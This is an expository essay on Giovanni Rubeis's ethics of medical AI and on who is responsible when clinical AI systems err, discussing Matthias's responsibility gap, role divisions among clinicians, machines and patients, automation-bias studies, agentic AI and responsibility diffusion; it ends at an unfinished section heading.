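# Giovanni Rubeis on who is responsible when medical AI makes a mistake

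## Giovanni Rubeis and the question of responsibility for medical AI

Doctors, nurses and health administrators use medical AI, software that learns from data, in diagnosis, treatment, nursing and planning. A common form is the clinical decision support system, which gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. These systems make mistakes, and it can be hard to say who is responsible. Suppose a system marks a scan as clear, a radiologist accepts the finding, and a tumour goes untreated for a year. The radiologist can blame the software, which the hospital told her to use. The developer can blame the radiologist, who made the final decision. The hospital can say that it bought a reputable product and gave it to a qualified doctor. The blame may fall on whoever works most closely with the patient. In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference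 abstract, Wiliński and Ranisch see considerable potential for medical staff to become scapegoats for what AI has caused.

Giovanni Rubeis, an Austrian philosopher and medical ethicist, holds that people are always responsible when medical AI makes a mistake, because people choose a system's data, design and purpose. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether people can be responsible when the software has learned its behaviour and nobody could have predicted the error.

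### Rubeis and his book

Rubeis worked at Heidelberg's institute for the history and ethics of medicine from 2019 and became professor of biomedical and public health ethics in Krems in 2021, according to Karl Landsteiner University's *Curriculum vitae*. In March 2026 he moved to the University of Graz as professor of health care ethics, a chair in the Faculty of Catholic Theology.

His main work on the subject is *Ethics of Medical AI* (2024). The first part covers definitions, the history of the technology and the foundations of medical and data ethics. The second part has chapters on practices, relationships and environments, and closes with "seven lessons for the present". Those three chapters correspond to the book's thesis, which, according to Karl Landsteiner University's *Pioneering Book Explores the Ethics of Medical AI*, is that AI is changing how clinicians work, how they relate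 to patients, and the settings in which care takes place. This account of the book is based on reviews, its chapter list and Rubeis's statements elsewhere.

Of the reviewers, Chelsea Ma, a student at Stanford, says the most about responsibility. In her reading, Rubeis argues that medical AI may look autonomous, but people design it, and it carries their choices, biases and priorities. In *Ethics of Care in the Era of Algorithms*, she quotes him (p. 161) as writing that delegating tasks to AI "does not absolve humans of their ethical responsibilities" and calls for closer scrutiny of the decisions built into the technology. Her review is not careful on every point, since she places Rubeis at Greifswald, which the university pages contradict, but the quoted thought matches what he has since said in an interview. She adds that he chose the word "lessons" to suggest reflection and adaptability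 over rigid directives, so the lessons probably don't include a rule for deciding which person is responsible for a given error.

An AI system translated the book from English into German as *Ethik der KI in der Medizin*, under Rubeis's supervision. In the University of Graz's *What is ‘Dr AI’ supposed to decide, Giovanni Rubeis?* (2026), he said that some passages were excellent, but two sentences later there were glaring errors. Among other things, the system had put technical terms such as "informed consent" into German. He had to check and revise the whole text. This is a low-stakes version of the arrangement he recommends for medicine, in which the machine does part of the work and a named person answers for all of it, and it shows how much work that arrangement can leave for the supervisor.

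### Critical medical ethics

Rubeis calls his general approach critical medical ethics and sets it out in *Grundzüge einer kritischen Medizinethik* (2024), an article whose title means "foundations of a critical medical ethics". He argues that medical ethicists concentrate on the relationship between doctor and patient and overlook how money, law, unequal access to care and technology companies shape it. He thinks more surveys and interviews will not fix this, because researchers also need concepts to help them decide what to look for.

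He takes three such concepts from the Frankfurt School, the tradition of social philosophy associated with Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, and applies them to patient self-determination.

- **Dialectic** is the contradiction between what a concept promises and what exists. Where patients formally have a right to decide but cannot in fact exercise it, Rubeis concludes that the conditions need changing and the concept should stand.
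- **Totality** is the relation of the individual to society as a whole. How far a patient can decide freely depends on social position as well as on the conversation in the consulting room.
- **Instrumental reason** is thinking that looks for efficient means and never examines the ends. Rubeis's example is assistive technology for older people, which its advocates present as the answer to a shortage of carers when better pay and training would also be answers.

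He also draws on feminist, postcolonial and queer theory and on the social study of science, which matters most for AI. He argues that data come out of social practices, so a system may not address the needs of groups that its data under-represent. Companies also build and sell these systems within a business model that ethicists rarely consider in their analysis.

The article bears fairly directly on medical error, though that is not its subject, and one passage comes close to stating the connection. Rubeis cites Alexander Mitscherlich, who wrote about the crimes of doctors under National Socialism, for refusing to deal with guilt by pushing it onto individuals and instead examining medicine as a social practice. In the case of the missed tumour, investigators who took Rubeis's approach would look beyond doctor and patient. They would ask whether the radiologist was careless, but also who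 lengthened her worklist when the software arrived, whose scans the developer left out of the training data, and who decided that the product was good enough to buy. Different people made these decisions, and some of them had more time and better information than she did.

Widening the search like this risks letting each participant blame an error on its social background, which does not help the patient. Rubeis's three concepts help to identify contributors but not to rank them. He presents the article as a first step and admits that its treatment of the theories is cursory. In *Review of Ethics of Medical AI*, Philip Effiom Ephraim (2026) also wants more in the book on economics, such as which companies dominate the market and who cannot afford the products. If Ephraim is right, the book lacks detail that an inquiry into responsibility would need, because the firms that build the systems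 are among those who might be held responsible.

### What it means to be responsible

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and a harm, and arguments about medical AI often slide from one to another.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome, usually because one had enough knowledge and control. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. The three do not always occur together. A hospital may have to explain to the patient why it bought the system even if the purchase was sensible. Under some legal rules, a developer may have to pay for a defect that reasonable care would not have caught. A radiologist who approved the finding without checking it deserves blame even if, by luck, the patient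 comes to no harm and no one owes compensation.

Responsibility can also be backward-looking, which concerns who should answer for what has happened, or forward-looking, which concerns whose job it is to make things go well from now on. A developer that learns its system misses tumours in one group of patients has a duty to repair it, whoever was to blame for the first misses. The philosopher Daniel Tigard has developed a forward-looking notion that *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, calls corrective responsibility. Forward-looking duties are easier to assign in advance because someone can accept them without admitting fault.

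### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The standard challenge to a view like Rubeis's comes from Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system contributes to harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. John Danaher, a philosopher of law at Galway, described the paper to The Irish Times (2023) as an obscure article in an obscure journal, but it is now the usual starting point for discussing the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) credit Matthias with introducing the problem before they distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap.

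Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias argues that this is because the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by stating in the manual how the machine will behave, which lets the operator predict it. For example, if I burn down my house while using a candle normally, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode.

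Learning systems upset this division. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning system does not follow rules that a programmer wrote line by line. It forms its behaviour from examples and, in some designs, goes on changing it during use.
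3. The manufacturer and the operator therefore cannot, even in principle, predict what the system will do in each new situation, and often nobody can supervise it closely enough to step in.
4. So when it errs, neither of them had sufficient control over the error.
5. So nobody is justly responsible for it.

Most of Matthias's article defends the second and third steps by describing how each technique gives the programmer less control than the last. In an older expert system, the knowledge consists of explicit rules, which an engineer can read and correct. In a neural network, it is stored in a large matrix of numerical weights, and an engineer can only run test cases and observe the output. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, there may be no finished product to test, because the system keeps exploring while in use. Its maker then has to permit errors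 because the system needs to make them to learn.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms. A healthy patient is wrongly diagnosed with cancer and suffers emotionally and financially. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame, because shifting the errors towards the less dangerous kind was the best anyone could do. He also doesn't think a human expert could confirm each diagnosis, since the system is meant for places that have no such expert. And he doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines. That leaves a choice between blaming people for what they could not control and finding a new way to deal with the gap.

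The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after delivery. If the developer fixes a network's weights before selling it, nobody can read its reasoning, but somebody can measure how often it is wrong and for which patients. Matthias replies that such statistics cannot rule out a particular error and so do not settle who is responsible. That seems too quick, because doctors routinely rely on laboratory tests with known error rates, and a doctor who orders one is responsible for the decision to rely on it, even though she cannot say which results will be false. Unlike the remote clinic in his example, the radiologist in the opening case is also an expert and has the scan in front of her. Whether she had the time and independence to disagree with the software depends on how the hospital has organised her work.

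Matthias leaves room for this reply. In a note on a learning elevator that strands an executive, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers. In another, on the cancer system, he says that society as a whole has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to be greater. Someone made those decisions with at least a rough idea of the risk, so the gap he identifies concerns the individual output, and people can still be blamed for choosing to build, sell and use the system. He treats law even more loosely, saying at the outset that he will mostly discuss moral and legal responsibility together. But a gap in blame need not be a gap in liability, because a legislature can make someone pay without proof that anyone had control.

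### The claim that responsibility stays with people

In the interview of 23 July 2026, the University of Graz asked Rubeis whether AI is beneficial or dangerous for medicine. He replied that it can be both, depending on who designed it, why and how, with what data and for what purpose. Because its performance depends so heavily on factors that people control, he said, "ultimate responsibility must always remain with us humans". He also attributed bias to people rather than to the AI itself, because they introduce it through the data they supply or the way they design the algorithm. Diverse data and technical checks can reduce bias, he said, but not eliminate it.

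Rubeis's argument is missing a step. It moves from the fact that people's choices shape what the system does to a conclusion about responsibility. Matthias could accept that fact, since the programmers he describes also chose the architecture and the training method. He denies only that these choices gave them control over the particular mistake. Rubeis needs a further premise, such as that whoever chooses to build or use a system, knowing that it will sometimes err, is answerable for the errors that follow. On this premise, control over the decision to take the risk is enough, even without control over each output. That is plausible for a hospital that had the error rates when it signed the contract, but less plausible for a junior doctor who found the software already installed.

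The sentence can also be read as either a description or a demand. As a description, it means that some person is to blame for every harmful error, and a single freak error that no test would have revealed would count against it. As a demand, it means that people should not hand responsibility over and should arrange matters so that somebody always holds it. The words "must" and "remain" fit the demand better, as does the rest of the interview, in which Rubeis wants ethics considered from the start of development. An earlier article of his also supports this reading. According to Karl Landsteiner University's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2024), he argued there that nobody can predict whether AI will make medicine better or worse, but that people can steer its development. If he means the sentence as a demand, he can concede to Matthias that gaps occur and answer that it is up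 to people to close them.

Rubeis's worry about money gives him a firmer reply. He told the University of Graz that if health systems adopt AI only to cut costs, those who can afford it may see a human while everyone else gets the machine, and the system could "get away with" misdiagnoses because it remains financially viable. In that case, a manager has compared the savings with the expected harm and carried on. That manager knew the relevant facts and had alternatives, which is all that Matthias's condition of control requires, so there is no responsibility gap, however opaque the software may be. Matthias has since come round to a similar concern with power. He told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

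The claim does not identify which humans are responsible. "Us humans" includes the radiologist, the developer, the manager and the official who approved the product, but the patient with the untreated tumour needs to know which of them to ask.

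## Dividing tasks and duties before a system is used

A hospital can decide who does what before it uses an AI system. If it asks who is responsible only after an error, everyone blames someone else, as in the missed-tumour case. In *Einsatz von KI* ("the use of AI"), the slides of a 2025 lecture on nursing, Rubeis sets out the roles that professionals, machines and patients might take on. His scheme amounts to a moral division of labour, though he does not use that phrase. It allocates tasks and the duties attached to them, but the slides cover the tasks much more fully.

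### Roles for professionals, machines and patients

Rubeis gives each party three possible roles. He combines six of the nine into one arrangement he wants and one he doesn't.

| | Desirable | Undesirable | In neither arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional** | Enhanced practitioner: works with AI support and concentrates on patients | Supervisor: monitors the automated processes that have replaced nurses, and talks to patients when necessary | Mediator: communicates between AI and patient, and loses autonomy |
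| **Machine** | Enabler: supports decisions and takes over time-consuming tasks | Substitute: replaces doctors | Mediator: carries data and messages between doctor and patient |
| **Patient** | Empowered patient: gains autonomy and confidence | Emancipated customer: leaves the role of patient behind | Data double: a data model represents the patient |

Rubeis likes the first arrangement because the software supports good practice and frees the nurse to fit care to the individual. In the second, the nurse and patient lose their relationship for the sake of a more efficient process. He also associates this arrangement with a loss of autonomy for the nurse, dehumanised care and a vulnerable patient.

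An emancipated customer can still be vulnerable, and she is easy to blame when an app she picked herself is wrong. In an earlier paper, *“Democratizing” artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022) criticise the cardiologist Eric Topol's idea that patients who own their health data can face doctors as equals. They say there is no clear evidence that mobile health technology makes patients more autonomous, and they cite critics who think that talk of empowerment moves responsibility from the community to the individual and saves money on staff. Rubeis added in AITEC Podcast's *#4 Giovanni Rubeis* that people can be responsible for their own health only up to a point, because their genes and social circumstances differ.

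Three parties with three possible roles each allow 27 combinations, and Rubeis rates two of them. Many real arrangements will fall between those two, such as a helpful system used by a well-supported nurse who looks mostly at the patient's data double.

The scheme probably applies to doctors as well. The lecture was about nursing, but its slide on machines refers to replacing doctors and to mediating between doctor and patient. The definitions don't depend on nursing, and they fit the radiologist too. Ephraim describes chapter 6 of *Ethics of Medical AI* as covering relationships between doctors, nurses and patients, but neither he nor Ma mentions the scheme's role names in reviewing the book, so it is unconfirmed whether the chapter uses them for doctors.

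### What each professional can answer for

Rubeis does not work out what a person in each role is responsible for, but one can infer it from what that person knew or should have found out and what she could have done about it.

An enhanced practitioner sees the patient, can compare the software's output with her own findings and decides whether to follow it. She can therefore answer for that decision, particularly if she ignores a symptom that contradicts the output, but not for a flaw in the training data that nobody told her about. Rubeis told the AITEC Podcast that doctors used to receive data and sort the relevant from the irrelevant themselves, whereas with AI they receive a model built on the patient's data, and much of the selection has happened before they meet the patient. If the developer left out a variable that mattered, the doctor may not be able to tell. The developer should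 answer for the selection and tell users what it excludes.

A mediator knows what the system recommended and how the patient reacted, but has little influence on the recommendation or the treatment. She can answer for explaining the output accurately and passing the patient's doubts to someone who can act on them, but not for whether the output is true. Patients may not see the difference. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, expect patients to look to doctors to explain or even guarantee what AI systems recommend. A hospital that uses staff as mediators should tell patients who is responsible for the recommendation.

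The supervisor has the most formal authority but may know the least about any one patient, because she watches many processes and sees only alarms and summaries. She can stop a process, so she can answer for ignoring an alarm or letting a visible pattern of errors continue, but hardly for a single wrong output among hundreds that looked normal. The manager who decided how many processes she should watch has to answer for most of the other errors. Unless the manager is assigned that responsibility, the supervisor is likely to become what lawyers call a liability sink, someone who is legally liable for errors she could not really control.

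These roles depend more on working conditions than on job titles. The hospital in the missed-tumour case may call its radiologist an enhanced practitioner, but if it doubled her worklist when the software arrived, she is in practice a supervisor. The hospital can then fairly expect less of her, and it should take on more responsibility itself.

The scheme gives no role to the hospital, the developer or the regulator, which is a serious omission. Eva Winkler fills part of this gap in slides for the German Medical Association. She gives the doctor duties of care, control over the system's use and the final decision. The institution selects and evaluates systems and trains staff, and the legislator handles approval. The duty to evaluate therefore falls to an organisation that can obtain test results and refuse to buy. Her division still leaves out the developer, who knows most about how the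 system was developed.

### Nurses as "guardians of humanity"

In past debates about technology in nursing, nurses were seen as guardians of humanity who defend patients against dehumanising machines. In *Guardians of humanity* (2020), Rubeis argues that this role persists as a duty to soften the bad effects of digital technology. He thinks nurses should refuse the role.

His slides list assumptions behind the role that he considers false. These are that humans and technology are opposites, that nursing is only care work in a narrow sense, and that other people develop AI and introduce it from above, leaving nurses to reduce the collateral damage. Against the first, he draws on new materialism, a group of theories holding that a technology has no fixed essence and gets its meaning from how people use it. For example, a bed sensor that predicts falls might let a nurse leave a sleeping patient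 in peace, or it might let a manager cut the night shift. If the sensor is not dehumanising in itself, it makes more sense to give the nurse a say in what the hospital uses it for than to have her guard against it.

Rubeis proposes instead that nurses take part in developing AI, deciding about it and introducing it. He expects this to raise their standing and to benefit patients through more person-centred care. Responsibility is another reason to involve them, though Rubeis does not spell it out. A nurse who acts as a guardian has a duty without the means to fulfil it, because the important decisions were made before her shift. If she helped to choose the alarm threshold, she knows why it was set at that level and had a chance to object.

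The danger is that participation will be token. A nurse who attends two workshops, objects to the threshold and is ignored has gained no control, but the vendor can say that nurses helped design the product. Rubeis includes decision-making, which suggests that he wants more than consultation, but he does not say whether nurses should have a veto or who would cover their shifts while they sit on committees. At a minimum, a hospital should record the objections and the name of whoever overruled them.

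### Who should decide and oversee

Rubeis makes a similar case for patients and the public in the 2022 paper. He and his colleagues narrowed 2,071 search results to 35 documents and studied what the writers meant by "democratizing" AI in medicine. Some meant that AI would make medicine more democratic, which is Topol's view. Others wanted clinicians without programming skills to be able to build AI tools. A third group wanted wider access to data and better oversight of it. A fourth wanted democratic control of AI, either through direct public involvement or through laws and regulators.

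Rubeis and colleagues take a position closest to this last group's. They invoke the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it, and call for democratic control of the infrastructure that companies use to develop and distribute medical AI. They acknowledge that this is far off, since private companies shape the technology almost alone and citizens have virtually no part in the decisions.

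Wide participation can make responsibility for medical AI harder to assign. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) note in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that policy documents, including the EU's strategy on trustworthy AI, often present collaboration as the way to make AI ethically acceptable. But if forty people shaped a purchase, each can say that the others agreed, and it becomes unclear who should answer for what. This is called responsibility diffusion. *Why care resists coding* (2026), a paper in *BMC Medical Ethics*, raises the related worry that sharing care between AI and humans can diffuse accountability unless governance and clinical work are designed to keep it clear which humans answer. So a hospital should separate consultation from the decision itself. It can consult nurses, patients and technicians and still name one person who approves the system and can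 withdraw it.

A committee could agree with all seven of the book's closing lessons and still not know who should check the error rates. Rubeis (2024) calls the lessons a compass in *Instead of a Conclusion*, and according to Ma they emphasise transparency, accountability and attention to the social causes of ill health.

Rubeis gave a more usable standard on the podcast, saying that a system has to work for everyone or medicine cannot use it. He was answering a view he hears in Austria, that bias matters less in a country with few Black people. Taken literally, the standard would exclude every system, since he also thinks that nobody can eliminate bias completely. A workable version would require the hospital to find out, before buying a system, which groups of patients it performs worse for, and to provide an alternative for them.

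### Whether clinicians can check the output

The desirable arrangement works only if the enhanced practitioner can tell when the support is wrong. Many clinicians doubt that they can.

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews held between August and November 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of the clinicians said they lacked the technical expertise or resources to assess an AI system independently, and relied on developers, review boards and internal regulators. One complained that European medical device rules include no real clinical validation step and wanted something like the phased trials used for drugs.

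This is a small study, and 18 of the 26 clinicians the researchers invited declined. The interviewer had set out to learn what information clinicians wanted, so responsibility came up only in passing. An AI expert said that doctors know a higher score is better on the usual summary measure of a model's accuracy, but that most probably assume the score holds for every patient. A model may predict well for one subgroup and badly for another, so a doctor who makes that assumption would miss the kind of bias that worries Rubeis.

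Some clinicians had found their own ways of testing. For an unusually fit 80-year-old, one would enter an age of 70 to see how a fitter patient might respond to the treatment. Mingels and colleagues treat this as a way of learning how a system behaves, not as validation. It also complicates responsibility, because the prediction is now for a hypothetical patient and the clinician has to answer for entering a false age.

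How people act when advice is wrong is stronger evidence of their abilities than what they say about themselves. An older experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*, tested how doctors respond to wrong advice. The researchers gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with diagnostic advice that was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

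About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. Only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors were right both times. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy, even though radiologists rated the advice worse when they thought it came from AI. So doctors who say they distrust the software may still follow its advice.

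This risk is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Gaube and colleagues found a broader tendency, since their participants followed wrong advice about as readily when it was attributed to a human. Their experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made alone. It also involved no actual AI, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often doctors accept errors from today's systems. Better systems may make checking harder, because a doctor who sees a wrong output once a month has less reason to stay alert than one who sees it in a quarter of her cases.

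Gaube and colleagues suggest that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance, since doctors normally ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves. A hospital could go further and have the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the software's. This would make her check more independent, but it would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. In the arrangement Rubeis considers desirable, practitioners would have more time for patients and remain in charge, but a hospital may have to give up some of one to get the other.

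Training has limits. Rubeis wants professionals to learn how to use AI tools and to understand their ethical implications, but Ephraim asks where staff should begin in poorer countries, whose health systems lack money, people and equipment. Even a well-trained doctor cannot measure a system's error rate from the patients she sees. On the podcast, Rubeis gave the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment. He recalled that it agreed with the hospital's panel of cancer specialists in about 98% of cases in retrospective tests, but that attempts to adapt it to the Korean health system failed because it was so focused on American medicine. The hospital has to test a system on its own patients before use, so that individual doctors don't have to discover such problems themselves. The clinician can then fairly answer for whether the output fits the patient in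 front of her, since she is able to check that.

### AI agents that carry out several steps

So far the machine has given advice and a person has acted on it. AI agents can act themselves, for instance by ordering a test or adjusting a dose. Ranisch and Salloch reserve the term "agentic AI" for networks of such agents that pursue a goal over many steps. In a hypothetical case they cite, a woman with pelvic pain consults a network whose agents act as general practitioner, surgeon, radiologist and pathologist, while others handle scheduling and insurance. Such networks had rarely been tested in healthcare when they wrote in February 2026, so much of their argument is about what is likely to happen.

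Rubeis's scheme is harder to apply here because one system can occupy several roles. An agent that summarises the woman's record is an enabler. If it then orders a scan without approval, it becomes a substitute for that step, and the doctor becomes a supervisor. Ranisch and Salloch expect overseeing these networks to resemble supervising junior colleagues or whole teams. The comparison helps in estimating the workload, but a junior doctor can explain her decisions and take some of the blame. If responsibility stays with people, as Rubeis holds, an agent can do neither in the relevant sense, so someone else takes its share of the blame.

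Errors also accumulate, since one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If a system gets each of a task's five steps right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step corrects them, it gets the whole sequence right only about 90% of the time (0.98 to the fifth power). A doctor who sees only the final recommendation is unlikely to find the step that failed. Agents that communicate in ordinary language leave a record that people can read, as Ranisch and Salloch note, but someone needs time to read it.

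The scheme can still work if the hospital applies it to each step rather than to the whole system. Ranisch and Salloch distinguish people who take part in the process from those who supervise it from outside. A hospital might let an agent propose appointment times under general supervision, because a mistake is easy to undo, but require a doctor's approval before any change of dose. The doctor is responsible for the approvals, and whoever set the agent's permissions is responsible for the steps that run without approval.

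Ranisch and Salloch fear a different outcome, in which patients get highly effective systems and in return give up being able to hold anyone responsible. On Rubeis's view, a hospital may not offer patients that exchange. If it can't name a person who answers for a step, it should not let an agent take the step alone. This rule is harder to apply when another organisation runs part of the network, because a hospital does not control an insurer's agent. But it can decide what its own agents may accept from that agent without a doctor's approval.

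## Tracing responsibility after an error

Even if a hospital names a responsible person for every step, it can still harm a patient, and someone then has to trace the harm back to the decisions that led to it. Rubeis has no procedure for this. On the AITEC Podcast, he said nobody had yet figured out who is responsible when something goes wrong, and he left open whether it might be the developers. But his remarks on other subjects give an investigator reason to question the clinician, then the developer, then the institution.

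### From clinician to developer to institution

Rubeis told the University of Graz that health professionals are responsible for making sure every patient understands the significance, risks and alternatives of a treatment. He was talking about patients who consult ChatGPT, but the same duty applies when the professional uses AI. In the case of the missed tumour, an investigator can ask whether the radiologist told the patient that she relied on software and that a second reading was possible. The duty doesn't cover every error, because she could explain all of this properly and still overlook the tumour.

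The investigator should also ask whether the doctor could have refused to use the software. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, imagine a doctor whose national advisory body has approved a system. Her hospital has paid for it, her insurer expects her to use it and her patient wants it. She may still be free to refuse, but she has much less freedom than the company had when it decided to sell the system.

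Rubeis questions the developer because bias enters through the training data and the design. Ma quotes a warning from the book (p. 117) that turning patients into data "risks reinforcing existing disparities" unless people deliberately correct for bias. Some of that bias predates the software. Rubeis pointed out on the podcast that clinical studies under-represent women, ethnic minorities and people over 60, although the over-60s need the most drugs. Data scientists tell him that better data are hard to get. He replies that developers have to collect them anyway, despite the tremendous cost, or they will produce an elite technology for an elite group. This seems to imply that scarce data might excuse a gap in a developer's training set, but not a failure to disclose it.

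A system can be badly designed even when its data are accurate. Smith and colleagues describe an experimental system for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because fewer of them had died in the recorded cases. They had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Nobody deployed the system, but a busy doctor who followed it might have sent such a patient home. Smith and colleagues would hold the doctor and the developer jointly responsible, since the doctor should have known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

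At the institution, the investigator looks for the cost-cutting that Rubeis fears, where a health system tolerates misdiagnoses because it stays financially viable. In his nursing lecture, he lists saving money among the usual aims of digitalisation, alongside relieving staff and improving care. He objects to AI used solely to cut costs, not to saving money as such. The useful documents are therefore the business case, the staffing plan and any error figures the managers saw before they signed.

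He also told the University of Graz that building in ethics from the start costs more at first but saves on compensation later. This is hard to reconcile with his warning, because a health system that can "get away with" misdiagnoses presumably doesn't pay compensation for most of them and would save little. His appeal to self-interest therefore works only where injured patients are compensated. Smith and colleagues make the same point about companies, which may sell a product with known faults because lawsuits cost less than repairs.

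In Karl Landsteiner University's *Giovanni Rubeis, Medical Ethicist and Philosopher*, Rubeis says that ethical issues in medicine are "always the result of medical professionals' actions". A hospital that wanted to end its inquiry at the radiologist could quote this statement, but it would be unfair to read it as a theory of software errors. He was speaking about medical ethics in general and resisting the idea that ethical issues come from outside the field. Ma reports a wider view from the book, which traces the ethical problems of medical AI to flaws in data collection, algorithm development and healthcare infrastructure.

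### An invented example

Suppose a hospital's X-rays contain 100 tumours a year, 80 in a patient group that is well represented in the software's training data and 20 in a group that is poorly represented. The software detects 95% of the tumours in the first group and 70% in the second. Radiologists then catch half of the tumours it missed, but only a fifth after the hospital cuts staff. For simplicity, assume these rates are the same for both groups.

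| | Well-represented group | Poorly represented group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Software misses | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Still undetected, full staffing | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Still undetected, after the cuts | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8 |

If the software had detected 95% of tumours in both groups, it would have missed 5 instead of 10, which suggests that the developer is responsible for the other 5 misses. The staffing cuts raise the number of tumours that nobody detects from 5 to 8, which suggests that the hospital is responsible for the additional 3.

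Comparing the developer's share with the hospital's means counting how many of the final 8 missed tumours each could have prevented. The figures of 5 and 3 are not their shares, because the 5 are misses before a radiologist looks and the 3 are misses afterwards. If the software had worked equally well for both groups, 4 tumours would have gone undetected despite the staff cuts, so the developer could have prevented 4. The hospital could have prevented 3 by keeping its staff. Together they could have prevented 5.5, not 7, because either of them alone could have prevented the same 1.5. For those, each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the miss. The remaining 2.5 would have gone undetected anyway.

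These totals don't show who failed a given patient. If he belongs to the well-represented group, the gap in the training data had nothing to do with his missed tumour. If he belongs to the other group, the gap accounts for 5 of its 6 software misses, but the totals don't show whether his was one of the 5. Nor do they show which 3 of the 8 undetected cases were due to the staffing cuts. The investigator needs the facts of his case, such as how long the radiologist had the scan open and how many others she had to read that day.

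The totals also measure what would have made a difference, not who was at fault. The developer may have told the hospital about the 70% figure, and the hospital may have bought the software anyway. Or the hospital may have asked how good the software was and been told only the 90% average, which is accurate but hides the problem. The totals are the same in both cases, but the hospital is much more to blame in the first.

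### Whether clinicians should carry responsibility alone

Smith and colleagues object to an arrangement in which software companies say that their products only inform the clinician's decisions. They call the clinician a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because she takes the blame that would otherwise reach the company.

Smith and colleagues hold that someone is responsible for a consequence if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. A company sells clinical software voluntarily. It may not be able to foresee a particular wrong output, but it can foresee that there will be some and that clinicians will accept a few of them. Smith and colleagues call these outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable". Warning users doesn't relieve the company of responsibility, because it also tells them that the system can detect things they can't.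 The clinician is at fault whether she follows a wrong recommendation or overrides a correct one.

Smith and colleagues address the objection that the clinician is in charge so that she can catch bad advice. They answer that she can question a colleague's reasoning but not an opaque system's. They concede that their argument is weaker if systems become understandable, which they doubt will happen. I think the dilemma varies more between tasks than they allow. The radiologists in the example catch half of the software's misses when they have time, because they can look at the same image. A doctor who receives a risk score computed from thousands of variables has much less to check it against.

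Rubeis can accept nearly all of this, since software companies are made up of people too. He disagrees with hospitals and vendors who take "humans remain responsible" to mean that the doctor is responsible. Some doctors also take it that way. In interviews for *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, most participants said that responsibility for care stays with the doctors and the team, though some mentioned sharing it with developers and with whoever recommends or imposes the tools. Doctors' willingness to accept responsibility is admirable, but it doesn't make it fair to place it all on them.

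Smith and colleagues want clinicians, institutions and companies to share responsibility. Each party's share would be decided by examining the incident, ideally using criteria agreed beforehand, though they don't say what the criteria would be. They also think it would be nearly impossible to find out which programmer contributed which part of a faulty system, so they would hold the company responsible as a group. That is sensible, but it stretches Rubeis's phrase "us humans", because a company can be responsible even when no individual in it did much wrong.

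### Responsibility diffusion

Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, prefer to talk about responsibility diffusion because they think the search for responsibility gaps starts from the wrong problem. Their example is a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. A traditional tumour board is a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment plan. The digital version learns from doctors' past decisions and scores radiation, surgery and drug treatment for a new patient. If the highest-scoring option harms her, those who might be responsible include the doctors, the hospital, the developers and perhaps even the people whose data went into the system.

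Bleher and Braun distinguish three kinds of diffusion of responsibility. It may be unclear what caused the outcome, who is morally responsible for it, or whom the law will hold to account. All three also occur without AI. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, so responsibility for a bad outcome may fall on the treating doctor, the medical director, the hospital or all of them. Bleher and Braun argue that a responsibility gap opens only when people manage diffusion badly. In the worst case, everyone assumes that someone else will act, as bystanders do at an accident. People who manage diffusion well may even divide responsibility more fairly than before.

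This account describes the 1.5 tumours a year that either the developer or the hospital could have prevented, where there are too many candidates for responsibility. But the account is an incomplete answer to Matthias, because no amount of managing gives anyone control over a particular output. Managing can only give someone a duty, such as checking the error rates every month, and that person can then answer for neglecting it.

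Rubeis speaks of humans in the plural, so he needs something like Bleher and Braun's proposal for "managing" the diffusion of responsibility. But the proposal works only if somebody has the task of managing that diffusion. Otherwise, responsibility for sorting out who is responsible becomes diffuse as well.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

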